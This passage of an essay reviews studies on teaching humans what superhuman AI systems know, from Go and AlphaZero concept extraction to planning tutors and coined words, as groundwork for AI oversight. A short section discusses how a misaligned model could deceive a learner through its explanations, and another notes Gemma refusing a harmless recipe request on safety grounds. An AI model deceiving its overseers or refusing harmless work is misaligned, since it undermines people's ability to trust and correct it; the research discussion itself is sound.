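Some players use engines in a way that could teach judgement. In an online discussion of Shin, Kim and Kim's study, a mid-level amateur dan player says that seeing only the engine's move is not very useful, because a slight change in the surrounding stones can change the best move. The player finds it far more helpful to try replies that the engine's main line leaves out. For example, if the engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, the player can enter the refutation, let the engine continue, and discover that the refutation fails because of one particular stone nearby.

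The player has then learned a condition for the move to work, and can look for that stone in other positions. A memorised sequence doesn't include this condition. An engine's normal display doesn't either, because the computer shows little about moves that don't work, as a 5-dan amateur called kvasir observes in petri's thread. The learner therefore has to try those moves.

The amateur adds that this works only for someone strong enough to judge many of the AI's answers. If that holds elsewhere, people with a small oversight capability gap will learn the most from questioning an AI, and those with a large gap will only be able to copy it. Even strength may not be enough, since the blog's author, who regularly studies with AI, reports constantly having to fight the temptation to stop thinking while it is on.

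### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could begin by measuring middle-game mistakes in points. According to an interviewee in *go lives*, players found KataGo more useful for study than earlier engines because it also estimates the score. Shin and colleagues already used KataGo to evaluate play. Researchers could use it to compare how many points professionals lost per move between moves 60 and 200, before and after 2017, in positions that were equally close. A clear fall in points lost would be hard to attribute to memorised joseki.

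For the opening, researchers need to measure how familiar each local position is. They could combine the corner patterns from *The dual edges of AI* with grades for individual moves, then separate moves that continue a common pattern from moves played after the position in a corner has become new. If players improved only in the common patterns, they mostly memorised.

Neither analysis would show whether players can judge a position they would never have reached themselves, which is closer to an overseer's job. To test this, researchers could show professionals unfamiliar middle-game positions and ask them to judge, unaided, who is ahead, by how many points, and which of two moves is better. Some positions should contain a popular joseki move that is wrong because of stones elsewhere on the board, so that players who rely on memory answer incorrectly.

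It is too late to use such a test for a simple before-and-after comparison of professionals, because they have trained with engines for years. An experiment with students could avoid this problem. A randomly chosen half would study one family of positions with an engine, and the other half would study the same positions without one. Both groups would then take the test without an engine, on the studied positions and on a different family. If engine study had given students only memorised answers, the engine group would do better than the other group on the studied positions but no better on the new ones.

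## Extracting concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Go professionals who studied with engines could see which moves an engine preferred, but they had to work out the reasons themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues from Oxford and Google DeepMind tried to get closer to the reasons in chess. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lack, turned them into puzzles and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles than they had before. Four players is a very small sample, but the study covers every step from finding knowledge inside a superhuman system to teaching it to human experts.

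### Human ideas in a network that never saw a human game

Concepts can be extracted from a network only if it stores its knowledge in a form people can find. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) tested whether AlphaZero does this, using concepts that chess players already had, such as king safety. Nobody had taught AlphaZero these concepts, because it learned chess by playing itself.

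AlphaZero's network processes a position through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To look for a concept, McGrath and colleagues took up to 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the concept's value in each. For the "bishop pair", for example, the value is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations, to predict that value, and tested the probe on other positions. If a simple weighted sum can predict a concept, the layer holds that information in an easily readable form.

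The researchers wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish, a conventional engine whose programmers had built in human chess knowledge. The probes predicted many of these concepts well. For many, accuracy stayed low for roughly the first 32,000 steps of AlphaZero's training and then rose quickly. The network's relative piece values also settled close to those human players use.

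A probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses it to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues say their method finds correlations, not causes.

They also found signs that the network computed something beyond the concepts on their list. Accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either selecting a move or computing something the human concepts didn't cover. As AlphaZero became stronger, its match with Stockfish's measure of threats improved but eventually declined. When they searched for patterns without human labels, they couldn't explain most of those in the later layers. They end the paper by asking whether people could learn something new from the network, beyond finding human knowledge in it.

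### From a line of play to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, took up that question. They write H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. McGrath and colleagues had mostly studied the overlap between the two. The new study looked for M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has. Their best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37.

A machine may play better than any human because it calculates more, because it applies familiar concepts in new ways, or because it uses concepts that humans lack. Schut and colleagues count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because their method finds the knowledge through AlphaZero's calculations.

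"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. It represents each concept as a concept vector, a direction in the activations of one layer. To score a position on a concept, the method multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the results, written v·z. This assumes that a weighted sum can capture the concept, and the paper acknowledges that the method will miss any concept for which it can't.

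A probe for a human concept needs labelled examples, but nobody can label examples of a concept that humans don't have. Schut and colleagues got around this by using AlphaZero's search. When AlphaZero examines a position, it settles on a preferred line of play, a sequence of moves for both sides, and rejects many others. Suppose it prefers a line because that line makes its pieces more active. Activity should then be higher along the preferred line than along a rejected one. They therefore look for a vector that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

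minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the rejected line, respectively. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, which removes those that aren't needed to distinguish the two lines.

Suppose a toy network has only two activations per position. After one move, the preferred line gives (0.9, 0.2) and the rejected line gives (0.4, 0.6). After two moves, they give (0.7, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.5). The vector (1, 0) works because 0.9 is more than 0.4 and 0.7 is more than 0.3. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first move because 0.2 is less than 0.6. The vector (1, 0.5) also works, but its second entry increases the norm unnecessarily, so the method selects (1, 0) over it. The condition as written also allows a vector of zeros, which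 has the smallest norm of all, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring the preferred line to lead by some margin.

Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since its choice between them may be arbitrary. They also compare the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

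In one position the method found, White's queen and rooks are attacking Black's king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to the back row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that any such label oversimplifies it.

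### Keeping what is teachable and new

One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched produces 16,384 numbers per position. With so many entries to adjust, it is easy to find some vector that separates two lines of play. They acknowledge that many of their vectors represented known ideas or applied to just one position, so they rely mainly on two filters to remove such vectors.

For the teachability filter, the researchers first collected prototypes for each vector, which are other positions where the vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that picked the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The filter discarded 97.6% of the candidates.

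To check whether students improved just because their teacher played better chess, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned much faster from the prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of them brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more than the others when tested on random positions, so part of the benefit was general, perhaps because the prototypes are richer examples of good chess.

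To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, Schut and colleagues had started from positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. A 75-point lead corresponds to an average score of about 61%, so even the weaker version was close to full strength. Humans may already have an idea that AlphaZero learned late, so the researchers also applied a novelty filter. They fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games into the network and reduced each set to a list of basic activation patterns. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of human patterns, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass that filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

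"Novel" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits grandmasters' games, so humans may already know the idea but rarely get to play it. The broader evidence that M − H exists is also thin. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and human games spanned 7,857, a difference of 5%. The difference was 3% in the layer that selects moves and close to zero in the two layers between them. Schut and colleagues point out that the raw board positions were about equally varied in both sets, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference. However, an extra direction in the network doesn't necessarily correspond to an extra idea about chess.

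The concepts that survived filtering are a heavily selected group, so a study that uses them can show that some machine-unique knowledge is teachable, but not how much. If AlphaZero has knowledge that even another network can't pick up from a few examples, the grandmasters never saw it. The filtering discarded 97.6% of the vectors, but many of those were probably never concepts at all, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

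### Concepts or familiar positions?

A concept vector may also respond more to how positions usually look than to the idea a chess player would see in them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, investigated this by adapting the method to a different network, which plays at grandmaster level on standard boards without search. They looked for six human concepts, including the knight outpost, an advanced square from which enemy pawns can't easily chase a knight away.

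The researchers fitted the vectors to standard chess positions and then applied them to 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start of the game. The rules and general principles stay the same, but memorised openings become useless. Strong players had labelled 40 positions for each concept. The vectors were right on 77–86% of standard positions and 71–77% of Chess960 positions, where guessing would score about 50%.

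Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks abstract understanding. They summarise the drop as 10–20%, but it ranges from 1 to 12 percentage points across the six concepts and three detection methods. The failure may also lie in the vectors rather than the network, because they fitted the vectors only to standard positions. Vectors fitted to Chess960 did no better on average, but they were fitted to only 240 positions, which is very few.

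They also found that human concepts became harder to detect deeper in the network, with detection falling from about 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They call the later representations "alien". One would expect this decline if the deeper layers contain machine-unique knowledge. But it would also fit the explanation that McGrath and colleagues considered for AlphaZero, that the later layers may just be selecting a move, which no longer requires tracking knight outposts.

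The Chess960 study had no human learners, but it does suggest a risk for the grandmaster experiment, because Schut and colleagues took their vectors from standard chess. Puzzles that share a vector may also share a typical arrangement of pieces, so a player could improve by learning to recognise the arrangement rather than the concept. Testing players on a few Chess960 puzzles built on the same concept would help to distinguish the two.

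### Four grandmasters, 103 answers

The four grandmasters were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held a world title. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written the paper by McGrath and colleagues and analysed AlphaZero's games for it, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's style well.

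Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that no other participant saw. In phase 1, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3, they tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they worked at home and had two hours for each test and one hour to study the solutions, which was the whole lesson.

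Schut and colleagues say each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the phase 1 puzzles twice, so each player attempted 24 to 32 different ones. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's, though according to the preprint, the right move for the wrong reason didn't count.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
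| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In the preprint, the fourth grandmaster scored 44% after the lesson, which corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version lists 7 of 15 but still reports the preprint's gain of 6 percentage points, although the new counts give a gain of 9. The difference hardly matters for the total, because in both versions this player solved one more puzzle after the lesson than before.

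Nearly half of the 11 additional correct answers came from the grandmaster who had solved nothing at first, so that player's score could only go up. The combined score of the other three rose from 33% to 49%.

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. In one of the first four, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, and retreated it to e3 only after Black attacked it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move leaves Black's king more exposed. This matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White comes out of that trade better if the pawn is on h6, and has a losing position if it isn't.

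In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn close to its own king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move useful and the plan behind it "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, and concede that the exact link between the two puzzles isn't obvious. They also found connections between the concept and the human concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. These descriptions fit a lot of good chess, so a grandmaster who learned the concept would struggle to explain it to a colleague or to say when it stops applying.

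The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts after studying AlphaZero's solutions. Their scores stayed the same on three and fell on two. Each test had four puzzles, which is too few to tell whether these concepts were too hard for humans to learn, the second set of puzzles was harder, or the grandmasters needed more than four examples. The same uncertainty applies to the concepts the grandmasters seemed to learn.

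### What else could explain the gain

Luck could explain some of the improvement. If the lesson had no effect, and each player was equally likely to do better on either set of puzzles, all four would improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight gains, three zeros and two losses, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. If the true figure is close to that minimum, the gain still passes the usual significance test, but by a much smaller margin.

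The players solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, and some may have been easier. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, which prevents systematic bias, but a set of four could still be easier by chance. Studies usually guard against this by having half the participants take the two sets in the opposite order. That was impossible here because only one player worked on each concept. The researchers chose to cover more concepts rather than assign more players to each, since they couldn't know beforehand which concepts a human could learn.

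The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After reading a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster would know that the answer is often a slow or strange-looking move, and might look for such moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players search for non-obvious ideas anyway and so should be less open to this priming than weaker players. That is plausible for a tournament game, but in the bishop puzzle the grandmaster chose the obvious move, and the student networks show that AlphaZero's examples can improve play well beyond the concept they illustrate.

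Even with four people, the researchers could have included a control by teaching a player one concept and testing that player on another. Equal improvement on both would have meant that the lesson taught AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concept. Other teaching studies include this kind of comparison. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), for example, compared people who received explanations with people who learned from examples alone.

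*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts. It suggests that strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss one critical move several steps ahead. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues also say, but it works here because of a queen sacrifice at the end of a particular sequence. The same sequence loses if one pawn stands a square further back. A player who overlooks the sacrifice has no reason to prefer the move, however well they understand weaknesses.

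If that is the usual reason for missing AlphaZero's moves, then much of the supposed M − H is calculation, which Schut and colleagues meant to exclude. Their filters don't establish whether they succeeded. A student network can learn to play a certain type of move without searching, and a human can perhaps learn to look more closely at such moves. That would be a useful habit, but the player would still have to calculate whether the move works in a new position.

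The scoring is also a problem, because a grandmaster could lose a mark for a move just as good as AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, the researchers didn't restrict the puzzles to positions with a single best move. AlphaZero's preferences between good moves can be arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at a well-known opening position in which many experts consider two replies equally good. Before any search, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave about the same probability to the other reply. A player who learned one network's preferences would score better on its puzzles without playing better chess. Kim and colleagues, who want models to teach such concepts in conversation, would instead ask learners whether a concept applies to a new board, which is closer to what the lesson was meant to teach.

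Schut and colleagues didn't test whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts a month later or used them in their own games. They also didn't test whether the lesson helped anyone notice a bad move by AlphaZero, since every correct answer was a move AlphaZero recommended. The tests relied on the players not to consult an engine at home, though the players' modest scores don't suggest that any of them did.

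Some of the study's limits may have reduced the gain. The training was very short, an hour with four examples per concept, and the players could only read AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, to learn why their plans fail.

### Later work on the engine and the result

AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the extraction exactly. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended the search for multi-move concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, and its code is public. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) followed the computation through a network from start to finish, whereas earlier work looked for single concepts at fixed points. Both papers are about interpreting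 engines, and neither clarifies whether people can learn what researchers find in them.

Schut and colleagues call their experiment a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, and say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger one. Others have begun to cite the result with more confidence. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites it as showing that AlphaZero's strategies contain new concepts that grandmasters can learn, but doesn't mention that the study had four participants.

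A larger study wouldn't need access to AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues published every puzzle they used. Other researchers could give the puzzles to a few dozen strong players and have half of them study equally surprising positions unrelated to the concepts. If both halves improved by the same amount, the grandmasters in the original study had probably learned to expect strange moves.

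## Other ways of teaching people what a model knows

The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' experiment learned by studying AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles they had already tried. Other researchers have let people practise against a machine, graded their decisions one at a time, or reduced a computed strategy to a single sentence. Most of these experiments use simple games for which a computer can work out a very good strategy. They can therefore have control groups and hundreds of participants, but their lessons are much easier than AlphaZero's.

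### Practising against a chess computer

Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay as a natural experiment, with data on over 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Before 1977, ratings in the two regions developed in parallel. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference faded once the computers reached the Soviet Union.

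Access raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points on average, which increases a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. This small gain is an average over all players who lived where computers were on sale, including those who didn't use one, so those who did presumably gained more. Gaessler and Piezunka also graded the moves with the engine Stockfish. Move quality seemed to improve, but not by a statistically significant amount.

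The chess computers seem to have helped mainly as practice opponents. Players gained less if their country held many chess events, where they could find human opponents, or if they were already stronger than the best computer on sale. The early models played at amateur level at best, so people learned very little from them that human players didn't already know.

Computers play at a steady level, so practice against them also left out the blunders people make when they are tired or distracted. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth by Stockfish's evaluation. An opponent's blunders helped players with access to computers less than they helped players without. The players with access also entered fewer tournaments, so they had less practice against people who make such mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program might teach better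 if it occasionally blundered. The same could apply to overseers, since somebody who trains only on an AI's good output gets no practice at noticing bad output.

### Grading every decision

A player who loses to a computer still has to work out which move was the mistake. If researchers have already computed the best strategy, a tutoring program can grade each decision as the learner makes it. Callaway and colleagues built such tutors for a planning game in 2022, as Becker and colleagues (2022) describe in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*.

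The player chooses a route across a map on which every location hides a reward. Clicking on a location reveals its reward for a small fee, and each click stands for one step of planning. The rewards vary most at the far end of the map, so it is best to look there first, but people often neglect it. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) reports that people already plan close to optimally in some situations but make systematic mistakes in others, so a tutor has most to offer in games like this one.

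The tutor displayed praise after a good click and made the player wait after a bad one, with longer waits for worse clicks. People who trained this way then planned significantly better in a different version of the game, which suggests they had learned more than the answers to particular maps. The tutors in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) instead demonstrate the strategy step by step. Becker and colleagues report that tutors using demonstrations improved people's planning in much larger versions of the game.

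The strategies in this line of work suit people by design. The computer doesn't look for the strategy that earns the most. It looks for the one with the highest value after subtracting the cost of thinking:

value of a strategy = expected reward of its choices − cost of the time and mental effort it takes

This method gives a strategy a bad score from the start if it is too laborious for a person, whereas Schut and colleagues started with whatever AlphaZero had learned and then discarded what was hard to teach. The drawback is that somebody has to describe the whole problem mathematically before the computer can solve it. That is feasible for a map with hidden rewards, but nobody knows how to do it for reviewing a legal brief.

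### One sentence of advice

People can also learn a strategy from written advice. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) turned computed strategies into flowcharts. Becker and colleagues, who used a later version of the same method, first tested whether people would find step-by-step instructions easier. They gave 21 people a flowchart and 21 others handwritten instructions for the same strategy. With the flowchart, 69% of clicks followed the strategy, compared with 85% with the instructions. The participants didn't know that the clicks had anything to do with planning, so the test only measured how easy the advice was to follow.

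In the second experiment, 109 people chose mortgages and planned road trips. Half of them saw advice that software had derived from the computed strategy and the researchers had worded. For mortgages, the advice was essentially to start with the interest rates for the last 25 years. People with the advice picked the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for those without it. They also scored better on the road trips, 276 points against 237, although only half their clicks there followed the advice.

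The comparison group got no advice, so a sensible hint from a person might have worked just as well. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) included a comparison with human advice. Its participants managed a virtual kitchen in which a chef, a sous-chef and a server had to chop, cook and plate four burgers as quickly as possible. The workers differed in speed, and leaving one idle until a suitable task came up could save time.

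The researchers first recorded how people played without help. They then searched for the simple rule that would have improved those games most. A rule, ρ, tells the player to take a certain action whenever a certain condition holds. The method chooses the ρ that maximises

Σ Q\*(s, a_ρ)

over all the recorded decisions. Here s is the situation a player faced, and a_ρ is the rule's action if the rule applies and the player's own action if it doesn't. Q\* is the total reward the player can expect after taking that action and playing perfectly from then on.

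Suppose one rule would change 100 recorded decisions and save a tenth of a time step on each, while another would change five and save four steps on each. The method chooses the second rule because it saves 20 steps in total, compared with 10 for the first. This is a small-scale version of looking for M − H, because a rule that people already follow would change none of their decisions and so save no steps.

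The researchers then randomly assigned 2,328 new players to see this computed tip, a tip chosen by earlier players, a tip from a cruder algorithm, or no tip. In the easier version of the game, 35% of those with the computed tip played the last round perfectly, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. In the harder version, where the chef left after two rounds, 19% of those with the computed tip played the last round perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds in the new kitchen to play as well as those with the computed tip did in their first round there.

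The computed tip for the harder version was that the server should cook twice. Earlier players also recommended having the server cook, but only once, even though the better tip was on the list they chose from. New players were slower to accept the computed tip, presumably because the server is bad at cooking. The crude algorithm based its tip on what the best strategy did often, without considering how much each action mattered, and players did worse with its tip than with no tip.

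Bastani and colleagues argue that people combined the tip with their own experience. That is plausible, because how often the server should cook doesn't determine the rest of the plan. But the tip stayed on the screen in every scored round, as did the advice on mortgages, so both experiments measured assistance rather than teaching.

A one-sentence tip is easy to remember, so many players would probably have done well without seeing it again. Knowing when the advice stops being true is harder. With a full staff, players learned not to let the server cook, but following that rule became a mistake when the chef left. Players saw an announcement that the best strategy had changed, along with a new tip. An overseer who has learned a rule from an AI may have to notice such a change without being told.

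### Passing a discovery from person to person

An organisation that relies on trained overseers also has to replace them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann et al., 2025) tested whether a strategy found by a machine survives when people pass it on to one another.

Players made ten moves through a network, and each move won or lost points. They could see only the moves available from their current position. To reach the best moves, worth 400 points each, they first had to make at least three moves that lost 50 points each. A player who always took the largest immediate gain could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepted the three losses early could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. A small neural network learned the second strategy in about five minutes of training.

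The study had 1,155 human participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's solutions to four networks, copied each one and then tried the same network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

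In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that started with machines, at least one person in the second generation learned the strategy. In nine of them, people were still using it in the last generation.

In the second generation, where people could watch the machines directly, populations that had started with machines scored 405 points more per network than those that hadn't. Three generations later, the difference was 229 points, a little over half as large, though this figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 72 to 407). Each generation had only eight people, so a few poor learners could stop a discovery from being passed on. Brinkmann and colleagues expect larger groups to preserve discoveries better.

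People seem to have learned a principle, not just a list of moves. Every network was new to the person solving it. In each generation after the first, about 30–50% of the players in populations that had started with machines also wrote that they had accepted losses on purpose. The next generation never saw what they wrote, so the strategy spread only by example.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will last among humans if it is hard for people to find, reasonably easy to pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. In pilot experiments, people found the simplest strategies without machines and couldn't learn those that required long, exact sequences. Visible success also mattered a great deal, as 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine when they were shown the scores. In a computer simulation, adding machines to the first generation helped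 later generations when learners copied the most successful player, but not when they copied someone at random.

Go professionals can use game results and win rates to decide whom to copy. Overseers who check long reports or research plans often have neither, so they may not recognise a better method. The networks were also unusually easy to learn from, because the researchers had removed the roughly 9% in which seeking losses did worse than taking immediate gains, so nobody had to learn when the strategy fails.

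### Which gains last

| What the learner gets | Main result | Was the help available during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Games against a computer (Gaessler and Piezunka) | 11 Elo points | No |
| A grade for each decision (Callaway and colleagues) | Better planning in a different version of the game | No |
| Written instructions (Becker and colleagues) | Cheapest mortgage chosen 81% of the time, against 47% | Yes |
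| A one-sentence tip (Bastani and colleagues) | 19% played the harder game perfectly, against less than 1% | Yes |
| Examples from a better player (Brinkmann and colleagues) | 309 points more per network, averaged over four generations | No |

The results can't show which method teaches best, because the tasks and measures differ. The two large effects of written advice come from tests where people could still read the advice.

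Little of this evidence shows whether individuals retain what they learn. The mortgage and road trip experiment took about 18 minutes, and half of the participants in the network experiment finished within 14 minutes. Groups in the network experiment could keep a strategy through four handovers, but each member had to remember it for only a few minutes. The chess data span decades, but the players had computers throughout, so the ratings don't show how much skill they would have kept without them.

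### Asking the model

Written tips and recorded examples are the same for every learner. Kim and colleagues propose "agentic interpretability", in which a language model tutor could adapt the lesson to the user and answer questions. The tutor would also offer explanations unprompted, and the user would in turn gradually learn to predict the model. The proposal does not include an experiment on human learners.

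Kim and colleagues suggest testing learners by having them predict a model's judgments. Suppose a model has its own idea of what makes an answer good, and it explains in conversation that it rates flowery language highly. The learner then guesses which new answers the model would rate highly. The more guesses match the model's ratings, the better the learner has understood the concept.

A learner can pass this test without learning to recognise good answers, because the model may judge answers poorly. Knowing how the model judges would still be useful for oversight, since somebody who knows that a model overrates flowery answers can discount its favourable judgements of them. But the learner may adopt the model's standard instead, and then both will make the same mistake.

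Conversation depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues concede that it also covers only some of what a model does, so it can miss important behaviour, especially if the model is misaligned or tries to mislead the user. As a partial remedy for deception, they suggest questioning the model while researchers alter its internal workings. For example, researchers could switch off one component and compare the model's explanation of what changed with what actually changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control.

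Honest models can also mislead people by giving fluent explanations that are wrong. Kim and colleagues note that models have little insight into why they do well at some things and badly at others, much as native speakers follow grammatical rules they can't explain. The prediction test gives some protection, because a false explanation shouldn't help a learner predict the model's behaviour on new examples.

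Such a tutor is also hard to evaluate. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one, and experiments are expensive and hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing the method, then testing it on people at the end.

### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for a model's unfamiliar concepts. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin". Using an existing word for a model's concept is risky, because it encourages people to assume that the model's concept is the same as theirs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim prefer new words to longer descriptions in ordinary English, because people would have to repeat a description every time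 and couldn't easily combine it with other words.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts only the numbers for the new word. To capture what Google's model Gemma rates as "good", they had it write several answers to each request and score them. They then trained the new word so that using it to describe the desired answer made the highest-scoring answers more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely.

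When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was extremely *not* good. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, so the word reflected its standards to some extent. The effect was modest, though, as Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

The new word gives people a way to refer to the concept, but they still have to learn what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked a small version of Gemma to describe each word in English. They checked each description by putting it into a request in place of the word and measuring whether it changed the answers in the same way the word did.

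On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in Gemma's answers, and Gemma's own descriptions of those words produced 83%. Some descriptions were much worse. One word made Gemma use "like" about as often as intended, but Gemma's description of it produced only 32% of the intended change. The best single synonym for each concept produced only 39% on average.

The researchers had trained a word to produce one-sentence answers, and Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for it. When they asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", its answers shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median answer from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the two models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't.

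A description that works well on a model can therefore teach a person nothing. This is also a reason to be careful about using language models in place of human learners, since Gemini would have passed a test on the meaning of "lack" that most people would fail. Researchers could test people the same way, by giving them a model's description of a new word and asking which of two unfamiliar answers the word had produced.

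## Whether a taught overseer catches more of the AI's errors

No published experiment seems to have taught people what a superhuman AI knows and then tested whether they catch more of its errors. The Go professionals and chess grandmasters who studied superhuman engines got better at choosing moves, but nobody tested whether they could tell when an engine's move was a mistake. Researchers in medicine and education have measured how well people find errors in AI output, but their participants had only ordinary professional training or a short course on AI's weaknesses.

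### Performing and judging

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that radiologists who perform equally well when an AI is right can perform very differently when it is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

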